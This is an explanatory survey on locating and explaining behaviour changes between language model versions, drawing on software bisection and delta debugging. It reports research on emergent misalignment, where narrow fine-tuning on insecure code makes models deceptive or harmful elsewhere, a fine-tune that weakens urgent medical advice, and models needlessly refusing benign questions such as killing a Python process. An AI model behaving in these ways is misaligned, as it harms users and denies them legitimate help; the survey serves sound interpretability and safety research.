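# Explaining what changed in behaviour between two versions of a language model

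## Locating a behaviour change and explaining it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine each prediction. Companies often replace their models with new versions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. An update can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Developers usually notice this by asking both versions the same questions and finding that the share of refusals or wrong answers differs by more than chance would produce.

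One can know that two versions of a model differ without knowing what changed. Programmers face the same problem when a new software release breaks something. Their standard methods include reducing a failing input to the part that causes the failure and searching the program's history for the change that introduced the fault. How useful these methods are for language models depends on what one accepts as an answer.

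### One change, three answers

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers medical questions. Before an update, a user who describes chest pain and shortness of breath gets advice to call an ambulance. After the update, the same user gets advice to rest and see whether the pain passes. Several people at the company investigate the change.

An engineer compares the internal activity of the two versions and finds that they differ most in one layer near the end of the network. That layer is a *location*, a place where the difference lies. A location can also be a fragment of the input, a changed line in a configuration file, or a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training).

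A tester reads a few hundred pairs of answers and writes, "When users call their symptoms mild, the new version advises waiting, even if the symptoms point to an emergency." Anyone can check this *description* by writing new questions and looking at the answers.

Someone on the training team suspects that the new training data caused the change, because it contained many replies that played symptoms down. This is a *causal account*, a claim about what produced the change. The team can test it by removing those replies, training again, and checking whether the old advice comes back.

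None of these answers follows from the others. The engineer does not know which questions go wrong. The tester may be right about every future question and still not know which dataset to remove. The training team could repair the assistant without learning that the word "mild" was involved.

### How a version comes about

In pretraining, developers start with a network with random weights and adjust them over an enormous body of text until the network predicts the next token well. The resulting network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* describes post-training as starting with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the network to follow instructions. A reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences, can then score answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI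 follows the same order. It fine-tunes the network on ideal responses from people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning using reward signals from several sources.

A version of a language model includes the weights and everything else that shapes the responses a user sees. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), chooses settings such as how much randomness enters the choice of each token, and runs the model on serving software that spreads the calculation over many chips.

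A programmer can compare two versions of a program by reading the lines that changed. If the temperature that triggers an alarm has gone from 39 degrees to 41, the changed line shows that the alarm will no longer sound for a patient at 40. A list of changed weights can't be read this way. Fine-tuning a model with half a billion weights can move every one of them slightly. No single weight stands for a symptom or a piece of advice, and the effect of each depends on the rest. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call such differences "not generally interpretable". They add that reading the fine-tuning data instead often fails because the data are unpublished or too large.

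What an investigator can hope to find depends heavily on which part changed. It helps to keep five kinds of update apart.

With a *changed prompt or setting*, the weights stay the same and the difference is readable text. The change can therefore be located exactly without further analysis, but its effect can still be hard to explain. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026) placed ten worked examples of generic tasks, such as debugging code and planning projects, before medical questions to a model named Steerling 8B. The examples contained no medicine, but cautionary wording such as "not medical advice" rose by an average of 0.49 occurrences per response.

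In a *serving fault*, the weights and prompt are as the developer intended, but the software or hardware runs the model incorrectly. Searching the training data will not reveal the cause of such a fault.

A *narrow fine-tune* is further training on a small dataset about one task or topic. Researchers favour narrow fine-tunes because they are cheap to run and the researchers know exactly what the training data contained. Many of their test cases are *model organisms*, which are models that someone has deliberately altered to have a known behaviour so that others can check whether a method finds it.

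*Broad post-training* changes many things at once. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments to its training process separately and then combines them into a single updated model, so even the developer may struggle to tell which adjustment caused a given change in behaviour. The last kind, a *newly pretrained model*, starts again from random weights. Its layers and weights have no natural counterparts in the old model, so comparing the two means using their outputs or methods such as crosscoders that learn a set of features common to both.

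In emergent misalignment, the best-studied puzzle in this field, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully on unrelated prompts. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, produced the effect by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, against 0% for the original. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues instead presented the same vulnerable code in the training data as material for a security course. The code alone therefore cannot be the cause, even though the two datasets are nearly identical.

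### A definition of behavioural shift

Ciaperoni and colleagues give a formal definition of the thing that needs explaining. They treat a model's history as a sequence of versions M₀, M₁, …, M_T, in which some intervention (a fine-tune, a new prompt) turns each version into the next. For a chosen behaviour they assume a metric B that assigns every version a score, and they set a threshold ε. A behavioural shift occurs at version t if

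|B(M_t) − B(M_{t−1})| > ε.

The version before the shift is the reference model, M_pre, and the version after it is the updated model, M_post. An explanation must cover both models and the intervention between them. Someone who studies only M_post cannot tell which of its traits are new.

The worked example is a medical assistant. The original model recommends immediate medical help in 80% of urgent cases, and fine-tuning on medical facts raises this to 90%. A prompt that elicits step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%, without further changes to the weights. With the threshold ε set at 50 percentage points, only the 70-point fall counts as a shift.

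The paper dates from February 2026. A revised version, which cites work from August 2026, keeps the definition, the example and the list of ten requirements for a good explanation.

The definition is useful mainly because it forces people to name a metric, but what counts as a shift depends heavily on choices it leaves open, such as the threshold. In one of their experiments, Ciaperoni and colleagues set the threshold ε at 10 points, so a fall of 18 points counts as a shift. Under the 50-point threshold in the worked example, the same fall would need no explanation. The definition also compares only neighbouring versions, so a model that loses 9 points in each of five updates never crosses a threshold of 10.

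A single overall metric can make different behaviour changes look the same. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight harmful behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate had quite different rates of the individual behaviours.

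### From a location to an explanation

Five of the ten requirements distinguish explaining a difference from finding one, and Ciaperoni and colleagues try them out on a real version of the medical case. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a small open model with half a billion weights and 24 layers, on harmful medical advice. On 93 prompts that describe emergencies, the number of answers recommending urgent care fell from 27 (29.0%) to 10 (10.8%). This evidence is statistically sound but comes from a small number of prompts.

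*Localization* means finding where in the model the relevant change is. The researchers compared the two versions of a small model layer by layer, using a standard score for the similarity of internal activity, and found the widest gap at layer 22. Rephrased prompts and repeated fine-tuning runs gave almost the same profile across layers. In three larger models, the widest gap was at the last layer, where copying in the old model's activity trivially reproduces the old output. Using a modified score, the researchers chose layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-4B the modified score pointed to layer 15, but interventions there produced degenerate text, so they moved to layer 13. In Qwen2.5-14B it pointed to the last layer again, and they used the third-to-last to match the small model. A layer chosen this way is a reasonable place to run an experiment, but the choice is weak evidence of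 where the change is.

One can also locate a behaviour change in the words of the input instead of the layers of the model. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output, and subtracting the old version's scores from the new version's shows which parts gained or lost importance. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) did this for 45 pairs of small conventional classifiers. It distinguished updates that shifted what the classifier relied on from cosmetic ones, several of which left the ten most important features unchanged. On one representative medical prompt, Ciaperoni and colleagues found that "headache" was the most important word for the new model, while "mild" had gained the most importance since the old one. They rightly treat this as a correlation, since the subtraction doesn't show that "mild" changes the advice.

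*Specificity to the intervention* means that fine-tuning in general would not have had the same effect. The test is a placebo, a second fine-tune with the same settings but harmless data. The small Qwen model recommended urgent care in 36.6% of cases after training on correct medical advice, which is not significantly different from the original model's 29.0%, so the bad advice caused the harm.

A placebo model is most useful when it overturns a conclusion. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each emergency. The original model then recommended urgent care more often. The model trained on harmful advice barely changed its recommendations, but neither did a placebo model trained on creative writing, so we cannot attribute the weaker response to the harmful advice specifically.

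*Causal verifiability* requires intervening on the supposed cause and checking that the behaviour changes. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this with activation patching, overwriting the new model's activity at layer 22 with the old model's while the new model wrote its answer. The rate of urgent-care recommendations rose from 10.8% to 22.6%, about two thirds of the way back to the old model's rate. The same operation at layer 3 did not help. Patching from new to old lowered the old model's rate from 29.0% to 10.8%. The patched new model still recommended urgent care less often than the old model, but a language model that graded the answers for safety rated it slightly higher (3.73 against 3.57 out of 5), so how complete the repair looks depends on the measure.

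*Onset localization* means determining when the mechanism behind the shift appears in a series of checkpoints, and whether it appears before or after the behaviour. Bisection, the programmer's binary search through a program's history, is a natural method for this. The medical study does not answer either question, because the researchers did not examine checkpoints from the middle of the fine-tuning.

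The requirement of *calibrated claims* means that investigators must label each finding as a correlation or the result of an intervention. In the medical study, the full causal story runs from the training data to layer 22, then to weaker internal representation of acute symptoms, and finally to fewer urgent-care recommendations, but the evidence differs for each part. Patching, which is an intervention, supports the part about layer 22, while the part about symptoms rests on correlation. To study the data, the researchers ranked training examples by how closely each one's training signal matched that of a bad answer. One of the top examples explained away shortness of breath and jaw discomfort as anxiety or muscle strain. This suggests that such examples contributed to the change, but it does not show that removing them would restore the old advice. The placebo is better evidence about the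 data as a whole.

### Prediction and mechanism

The tester in the opening example needs a sentence that is still accurate for questions that weren't used to write it. None of the ten requirements covers this, but a separate line of research uses it as the main test.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, have a language model compare two versions' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and describe the recurring differences. They check each description on 500 other prompts, scoring how often the behaviour occurs and how often the description identifies the right version. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a blind form of this check, in which a second model reads a description and one new answer and rates which version the answer fits better.

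In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard, by which a good explanation helps someone predict what a model will do after an edit to the prompt. If misleading parameter names cause a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it, which one can test by running the edited prompt repeatedly and counting the errors.

A statement can pass the weaker test and still be wrong about the reason for the change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this underspecification: several distinct explanations fit the same inputs and outputs equally well. Suppose people who call their symptoms mild also tend to write short messages. The tester's sentence about "mild" would then predict new answers well even if the new version were responding to length. Removing the word while keeping the length the same would expose the mistake,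 which is a strong reason to use the stricter test. But no test on outputs can detect a difference that doesn't appear in them. Kempf and colleagues tried their methods on a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female, and missed the assumption because it never appeared in the answers.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of networks, have different requirements for an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to refer to real parts of the model and identify the causal process that produces the behaviour, so a correlation or a general law is not enough. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) states a further condition, that the explanation yield testable predictions.

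Work on emergent misalignment comes close to this ideal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that exist before any fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. The larger question is still open, because there are rival explanations based on such a latent persona, the intent implied by the training data, and properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues list these explanations and point out that the evidence for each comes from different models, data and code.

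A successful intervention is also weaker evidence than it appears, because large networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. Removing one pathway may change nothing because another takes over, and a patch that works does not rule out others that would work equally well. In the medical study, layer 22 was compared only with layer 3, so patching layer 20 or 21 might also have restored the urgent-care advice. *The Dead Salmons* also collects cases in which standard analyses, including causal ones, produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights, and it recommends running every analysis on such a network as a control. For analyses of an update, the placebo fine-tune serves a similar purpose.

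Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity, and asked them whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. The study covered single models and mostly simple behaviours, so it does not show what the same tools can do with a pair of versions. It does suggest that something found in a model's internal activity needs to be tested by experiment before anyone calls it a cause.

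An investigator's access to the models often determines which standard they can aim for. Anyone who can prompt both versions can test a description, but patching a layer requires both sets of weights, which makers of commercial models rarely release. Without the weights, investigators can still intervene on the prompt, as Ciaperoni and colleagues note, but they can then locate the change only in input regions and contexts, not in layers, so their causal claims are narrower.

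## What software debugging guarantees, and what it assumes

Programmers use bisection to search a program's history and delta debugging to shrink a failing input. Both methods come with proofs about what the search will return, but those proofs depend on assumptions about programs that often don't hold for language models.

### Bisection

Suppose a program works in version 0 and fails in version 1,000. A programmer tests version 500. If it fails, the fault was introduced in the first half of the history; if it works, in the second. Each further test halves the range, so ten tests are enough to find the first bad version. In general, this method, called bisection, takes about log₂ N tests for N versions.

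The method comes from compiler work at Cray Research, a supercomputer maker. In 1997 Brian Ness and Viet Ngo described what Cray did when an automatic test of its compiler failed. Cray applied the recent changes in order, one at a time, until the test failed, or used binary search to find the responsible change sooner. As the computer scientist Andreas Zeller notes in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (1999), Ness and Ngo wanted to remove the change that caused the failure so that everyone else could keep working, which was a separate job from understanding the failure.

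Git, the most common system for recording code history, includes binary search as a command, git bisect. Wang and Hong (2025) state in *Time Travel* that, given successive versions c₀, …, c_n of the code, binary search finds the culprit c_k if every version before c_k is good and every version from c_k onward is bad.

### Shrinking a failing input

A failing input has no history to search. If a 900-line web page crashes a browser, any line or combination of lines could be the cause. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, automated the search with an algorithm called ddmin. It needs a failing input, a way to cut the input into parts, and a test with three outcomes. The test fails if the failure in question occurs, passes if the program works, and is unresolved if neither is clear. The algorithm works as follows.

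1. Split the input into n parts of about equal size, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each part alone. If one fails, keep only that part and start again with n = 2.
3. If no part fails alone, test each complement, which is the input with one part removed. If a complement fails, keep it and continue with n − 1 parts, so that the parts stay the same size.
4. If no complement fails either, double the number of parts. Stop when every part is a single element and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

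In this example, an input has eight parts and fails only when parts 3 and 6 are both present. The table omits combinations that an earlier step already tested.

| Tests | Parts kept | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1234; 5678 | both pass | split into four |
| 3–6 | 12; 34; 56; 78 | all pass | test complements |
| 7 | 345678 | fails | drop 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3478 | passes | put 5 and 6 back |
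| 9 | 3456 | fails | drop 7 and 8, split into single parts |
| 10–13 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | all pass | test complements |
| 14 | 456 | passes | put 3 back |
| 15 | 356 | fails | drop 4 |
| 16 | 36 | fails | drop 5 and stop |

Plain binary search could not have continued after the second test, because each half contains only one of the two parts that matter. Testing complements avoids this problem.

Hildebrandt and Zeller prove that the result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. This holds because the algorithm stops only after it has tried removing each remaining element on its own. The proof assumes little beyond a test that gives the same outcome each time.

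A 1-minimal input may still contain material unrelated to the failure. Suppose a calculator crashes whenever it adds 7 and 8, and the failing input is (7+8). Removing one bracket causes a syntax error instead of the crash, and if a digit or the plus sign is removed, the calculator no longer adds 7 and 8. So ddmin returns all five characters, although 7+8 would be enough to cause the crash. Reaching that shorter input would require removing both brackets at once.

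Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an expanded version of the same paper, distinguishes two stronger properties. A failing input is a local minimum if none of its proper subsets fails, and a global minimum if no smaller part of the original input fails. Confirming even a local minimum of n elements by testing alone takes 2ⁿ − 2 tests, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 elements.

Guaranteeing 1-minimality takes far fewer tests. In the best case, where a single element causes the failure and every input containing it fails, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ n tests. A companion paper, *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, gives log₂ n for the luckier case in which every test fails. In the worst case, ddmin needs n² + 3n tests. For an input of 1,000 elements, this means about 20 tests in the best case and about a million in the worst. Later variants need somewhat fewer tests.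 *WDD* (2024), which accounts for the size of each element, needed 23% fewer than ddmin in an idealised simulation on 5,000 random lists.

In practice the amount of testing tends to be moderate. Hildebrandt and Zeller started with a 755-character C program that crashed the GNU compiler. They cut it to 188 characters after two tests and to 77 after another 731, in about half a minute. The shortened program ruled out the whitespace and the original function name as causes, but someone still had to work out why the compiler crashed on the rest.

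A smaller result can also be less informative. In one of Zeller's examples, printing a web page crashed the Mozilla browser, and ddmin reduced a line of the page to the tag `<SELECT>`, which creates a menu. A more general algorithm shrinks the failing input and also *enlarges* a working one until the two differ as little as possible. After seven tests, it had narrowed the difference to the single character `<`. A web developer could guess from `<SELECT>` that Mozilla had trouble printing menus, but not from `<` alone.

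### An update that broke a working program

Delta debugging also works on changes to a program. Zeller's first large case involved DDD, his graphical interface for GDB, a debugger that runs another program step by step. After GDB was updated from release 4.16 to 4.17, DDD could no longer pass arguments to the program being debugged. The GDB developers had changed 178,000 lines between the two releases.

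Zeller had no ordered history of these changes, so he could not bisect. His software grouped the changed lines into 8,721 changes. Rebuilding GDB took about 370 seconds, so trying every change individually would have taken 37 days.

Zeller used an algorithm older than ddmin. When both halves of a set of changes pass, it searches each half while leaving the other half applied. On the example with parts 3 and 6, this takes seven tests, while ddmin takes sixteen. An extension of the algorithm handles unresolved tests. GDB produced many of these, because a program with an arbitrary half of its changes applied usually does not compile. Most of the first 457 tests gave no result. Then a group of 36 changes failed, and twelve more tests isolated a single change. The search took 470 tests and 48 hours. In a second run, Zeller grouped changes that came from the same directory or file, or that used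 the same names. This run found the same change in 289 tests and 20 hours.

A change to one line of text caused the failure. GDB's developers had replaced the word "arguments" in a message with "argument list", which was better English. DDD extracted the arguments from GDB's messages and could not parse the new wording.

The search found only where the change was. Zeller could use that to explain the failure because he could read the changed line and knew that his own program parsed it. An investigator has neither advantage when a fine-tune changes half a billion weights.

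### The assumptions, applied to language models

Zeller requires three properties for his older algorithm to return a minimal set of changes. *Monotony* means that adding changes to a failing combination never makes it pass. *Unambiguity* means that one set of changes causes the failure, not two sets independently. *Consistency* means that every combination of changes gives a definite test result. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) still lists these as the core assumptions of delta debugging.

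Consistency is a problem for language models because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Models do have the advantage that they will answer almost any fragment of a prompt, whereas half a C program does not compile. At the rates in Ciaperoni and colleagues' medical study, someone who asks each version once about one of the emergencies will see no recommendation of urgent care from either at least 60% of the time.

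Errors of this kind accumulate over a search. If each test result is right 95% of the time, all the results in a ten-step bisection will be right only 60% of the time. For ddmin the danger is a false failure, which makes the algorithm permanently discard parts of the input needed to reproduce the real failure. In the eight-part example, twelve of the sixteen tests should pass. If each of those has a 5% chance of failing by accident, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Anyone who shrinks a prompt or bisects a series of checkpoints therefore has to repeat each test and compare rates, and the smaller the behaviour change, the more repeats this takes.

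Monotony fails when a behaviour comes and goes. Suppose a model gives the bad advice in versions 3 and 4, stops in versions 5 and 6, and gives it again from version 7 on. Someone who bisects versions 0 to 8 tests version 4 (bad), version 2 (good) and version 3 (bad), and concludes that the fault began in version 3. It first appeared there, but the fault that users now see came with version 7. A repeatable test guarantees only that bisection will end on *some* step from good to bad.

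Adding something to the training data can also cancel most of an effect, as the security-course framing did for Betley and colleagues' insecure code. An algorithm that relied on monotony would wrongly classify the insecure code as harmless because the framed dataset containing it was harmless.

If a failure has two independent causes, Zeller's algorithm returns one of them, and the programmer can undo it and search again. A search that reverts each change alone can miss both, because the failure remains each time. *A Synergistic Analysis Method for Explaining Failed Regression Tests* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program that works only after the programmer reverts two changes together. Similarly, a model that had learned the same bad habit from each of two datasets would keep it if only one were removed. Testing the removal of a dataset also means training again,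 which for a large model takes far longer than the six minutes that GDB took.

Bisection has particular trouble with causes that act only together. Suppose the eight parts in the earlier example are eight changes that a developer made one after another. Version 6 is the first to fail, and bisection finds it in three tests. But reverting change 3 would also repair the program, and the search doesn't reveal that change 3 is involved. When an update combines separately tested adjustments, as OpenAI's updates do, each adjustment could pass its own tests even if two of them interact harmfully. Delta debugging can find such a pair if each adjustment can be switched on and off.

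The last assumption concerns the *oracle*, the test that every search relies on to decide whether an output shows the behaviour in question. Zeller hardly needs to discuss it because, for programs, the test is usually as simple as checking whether a compiler crashed. Deciding whether a medical answer plays down a symptom takes judgement, and investigators who need thousands of such judgements usually get them from another language model.

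How well a model judges the effects of a code change depends heavily on the question it is asked. Anand (2026), in *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, studied coding assistants that store claims about a body of code, such as what a function returns, and must detect when an edit makes a claim false. The right answers came from running the code, which showed that a quarter of the 604 sampled claims had become false. Anand first asked five models whether each edit preserved the program's behaviour and counted every "no" as a warning about the stored claim. Precision, the share of warnings that were correct, ranged from 0.29 to 0.33 across the models, while flagging every claim would have scored 0.25. When Anand asked instead whether the particular claim still held, precision rose to between 0.71 and 0.97. Showing the models the claim but keeping the original question made almost no difference.

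This is a good reason for someone comparing two versions of a language model to give the judge a specific description to check, such as "the answer advises waiting", rather than ask whether the behaviour has changed. Rare changes remain difficult even with a specific description. Fewer than 2% of claims in Anand's full collection had become false, and at that rate the cheapest model's precision would fall from 0.79 to 0.17.

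### From the guilty change to an explanation

Software engineers have also found that locating the code change behind a failure does not explain how the change caused it. Yi and colleagues complain that developers rarely use automatic debugging tools, partly for this reason. Their example is find, a Linux program that searches for files. One test worked in version 4.2.15 and failed in 4.2.18, with 71 code changes in between.

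Standard delta debugging returned ten changes, two of which mattered. A refined variant returned only one change, the wrong one. Reverting it made the test pass because the program no longer called the faulty function, but the fault remained. The actual mistake was that a new function ignored the argument that specified how to treat symbolic links.

Delta debugging reverts a change and runs the program again. This is an intervention, and it shows that the change matters for that test, so Yi and colleagues are a little harsh in concluding that the method establishes only a correlation and not a causal relationship. But it doesn't show how the change leads to the failure, and without knowing that, one can mistake a workaround for a repair. The same worry applies to activation patching, which can restore an old behaviour without correcting whatever went wrong.

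Their own method reconstructs the route by working backwards from the failed condition through the executed statements, using a logic solver to find the smallest set of statements that made the failure unavoidable. It then reverts the code changes in that set and reruns the program. If this does not help, the method moves further back, to the conditions that determined whether those statements ran. For find, it identified the two relevant changes and the chain of statements linking them to the failure. One of the changes needed no repair, but it explained why the program called the faulty function.

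This works because every statement in a program has an exact meaning that a solver can reason about. A network's calculations are just as exact, but a reader cannot tell from the multiplications why the model treated a chest pain as mild.

Anand's study also shows that knowing where code changed is not enough to determine what the change affected. A testing tool called testmon records which lines of code each test executes, so it can identify almost exactly which tests an edit could affect. It flagged 87% of the claims that had become false, but only 41% of the claims it flagged were false. The rest were still true, even though an edit could have affected them.

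### Comparing a difference with what the author intended

Newer work compares how two versions of a program behave and describes the difference in words. Most code changes are supposed to change something, so a difference is not necessarily a mistake. Testora, the tool presented in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025), therefore compares each difference with the programmer's stated intention. It works on pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a title and a description.

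Testora prompts a language model to write up to 40 short test programs that exercise the changed code. It runs each program on the old and new versions and keeps those whose outputs differ. It discards differences that vanish when it repeats the run, and it shortens the remaining tests by deleting lines from the end as long as the outputs still differ. Finally, a language model reads the pull request and answers five questions, including whether the difference is more than cosmetic and whether it matches what the author wanted.

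One change to the scientific library SciPy was meant only to add support for another type of array. Testora found that a function for estimating entropy returned 2.5285 after the change, instead of 2.3588, on the same data. It reported the difference as unintended because the change's description didn't mention a new calculation.

Pradel collected 1,274 pull requests from four Python projects. Testora skipped 749 that seemed unsuitable, such as edits to documentation, and found a difference in behaviour in 100 of the other 525. In a wider search for faults, Testora found 19 regressions and 11 changes that had fixed a bug without the author noticing. Developers confirmed 10 of the 13 regressions that Pradel reported. A check took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in model fees.

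Testora's weak point is its oracle, the step that judges whether a difference in behaviour was intended. On 164 differences that Pradel had labelled by hand, 58% of Testora's warnings were correct, and it caught 60% of the unintended changes. When asked only whether a difference was intended, the same model caught 91% of the unintended changes, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A team that has time to read many false alarms might reasonably prefer the single question.

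Testora can only judge differences that its tests expose. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) is better at exposing them. Changed code is often in an internal function that users cannot call directly. DiffTestGen traces the program's calls backwards from that function to the public functions that lead to it, and gives the language model instructions for using them. After each round of tests, it marks the changed lines that no test has reached and prompts the model for tests that reach them.

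DiffTestGen exposed differences in 350 of 439 pull requests, compared with 251 for Testora using the same language model. When Testora wrote more than four times as many tests as DiffTestGen, it still exposed differences in only 277. Most of DiffTestGen's gain came from information about how to reach the changed code, which on its own raised the number of pull requests with exposed differences to 330. In 70 pull requests, only DiffTestGen found a difference. Testora's classifier flagged seven of these as regressions, and five were real regressions.

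Developers of language models can also compare changes in behaviour with stated intent, because they can write down what an update is for. The other steps are harder to transfer. Two runs of the same model often produce different wording, so Testora's filter for unstable differences would discard most of the evidence. Changed weights can affect the answer to any prompt, so investigators can't choose prompts by tracing calls backwards and have to find another way.

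### Selecting the relevant change

Sometimes the differences are readable, but there are far too many of them. In *Who Broke Me?*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) collected 100 cases in which a Python or JavaScript program stopped working after an update to a library, a package of code that many programs share. The median difference between the old and new versions of the library was 115,866 lines long.

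The tool BBCFixer runs the failing test under both library versions and records every call to the library and its return value. It then looks for calls whose return values differ. It ranks calls from the user's own program first, especially those in files that the error report mentions, and breaks ties by taking the earliest call. To find the relevant lines in the library's changes, it searches for the name of the top-ranked function. A coding agent receives those lines and the two return values and tries to repair the program.

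One case was a chat program that picks three cafés at random. When asked for three items, the old version of its library returned three, but the new version returned one regardless of the number requested. The library did not appear in the error messages. The agent identified the cause within five steps when it had BBCFixer's evidence, but without that evidence it kept editing the wrong function until it ran out of steps.

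Across all cases, BBCFixer raised the average repair rate modestly, from 49.7% to 58.0% with one language model and from 60.0% to 67.3% with another. Consistency improved most. With the first model, the number of cases the agent repaired in all three attempts rose from 33 to 42, while the number it repaired at least once rose only from 68 to 74. Without BBCFixer, the agent repaired 35 cases in some attempts but not in others, so a single run of a language model can be misleading.

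Chen and colleagues also gave the agent only half the evidence. With the first model, the repair rate was 51.3% when they showed the agent only which call had changed, and 53.7% when they showed it only library lines chosen without that information. Both rates are closer to the unaided rate than to the full tool's, though only one of the four comparisons across the two models is statistically significant. The location and the readable change seem most useful together.

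Looking for the earliest difference makes sense in a program because most calls return exactly the same value under both versions. But after a fine-tune that changes every weight, the two models' internal activity can differ slightly from the first layer on, and the first difference may be unrelated to the change in behaviour.

### Bisection with a language model as the judge

Wang and Hong point out that in real bisection, tests are often flaky, which means they pass and fail at random, and faults can come and go, so the condition P may jump from 0 to 1 and back. In their system, a language model reads the code changes at each step of git bisect, answers a fixed list of questions about their effect, and marks the version good or bad.

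Wang and Hong count a session as a success only if every verdict in it is correct. OpenAI's o1-mini, used off the shelf, succeeded in 23 of 31 sessions (74.2%). DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which they had fine-tuned for the task, succeeded in 25 (80.6%), but its results for individual categories add up to 26, so one of the figures is wrong. They report that the improvement is statistically significant at p < 0.01, but a paired test cannot reach that level when only two or three sessions change their outcome. All of the improvement was in sessions involving changes to error handling and launch safeguards, where o1-mini had failed every time.

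None of their nine test categories involves flaky tests, the problem that motivated the method, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can handle them. A model that reads code avoids the randomness of running a test but introduces errors of judgement. It also needs a readable difference at every step, which successive checkpoints of a language model do not provide.

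## Experiments that shrink a prompt to the part that matters

Three studies from 2026 apply delta debugging to language model prompts. They show how well the method finds the part of a prompt that matters, but each examines one model version at a time, so a comparison of two versions has to build on their results.

### Needless refusals

Some models refuse to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", although the user only wants to stop a program. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of ddmin to find the words that trigger such refusals. The method deletes whole sentences until one remains, then deletes words from it. For the Python question, it returns "kill".

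After each deletion, the researchers send the remaining text to the model once, with randomness turned off. A small judge model then labels the answer as a refusal or not. Three people checked 400 of these labels and disagreed with six, all of which wrongly marked an answer as a refusal. These are the errors that mislead ddmin, but they made up only 3% of the apparent refusals.

Zhou and colleagues then have another model rewrite only that fragment. When "kill" is changed to "terminate", the model that had refused answers the question. The rewrite doesn't change that model, so it would still refuse the next person who wrote "kill".

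Rewriting the fragment also tests whether it caused the refusal. This stopped 86% of refusals in a collection of prompts averaging 8 words, but only 52% in a second collection averaging 18 words. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figure to other triggers that remained in the longer prompts. But rewriting the entire prompt stopped only 64% of refusals in the second collection, so in many cases the model was probably responding to the subject and not to particular words. Some of those refusals may have been right, since the collection includes a request for ways to disguise illicit funds.

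### Long instructions

An auditing tool at Amazon Web Services compared contracts with the data staff had entered from them, and it kept reporting that matching account numbers differed. Its prompt contained 502 paragraphs of instructions, contract text and data. In *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) put a unique marker around each paragraph and told the model to cite the markers of the paragraphs it used in its reasoning, and it cited 21.

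The researchers searched these 21 passages without deleting anything from the prompt. To test a subset, they wrote the beginning of the model's answer, quoting only the passages in that subset, and let the model continue to a verdict. Three passages remained: the account number in the contract, the same number in the data, and an instruction that the two "should strictly match", with no exception for hyphens. Changing two lines of the prompt fixed the fault.

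This method relies on the model's own account of what it used. Zhu and colleagues checked these accounts by asking eleven models questions about invented family trees. When they removed the facts a model had cited, ten of the models answered at most 5% of the questions correctly. The eleventh answered 23% correctly because it found longer routes to the same answers. When given only the cited facts, every model answered every question correctly. In another test on a family tree, they planted false facts among 42 passages. The model cited 13 passages, and the search reduced these to seven that included the false facts.

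These are favourable cases because working out who someone's cousins are requires the right facts. But a model that gives worse advice because a patient wrote "mild" may never cite that word.

For a fault that came and went between runs, the researchers used a score instead of a search. They ran the same prompt ten times, treated the most common answer as correct, and gave each passage s the score

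score(s) = (share of failing runs that cite s) − (share of passing runs that cite s).

The highest score was 0.70. The scores pointed to an instruction that did not specify whether a contract or its later amendment took precedence. After the researchers added a rule, all ten runs agreed. The same score could compare two model versions if the new version's runs replaced the failing ones and the old version's runs replaced the passing ones.

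### Worked examples

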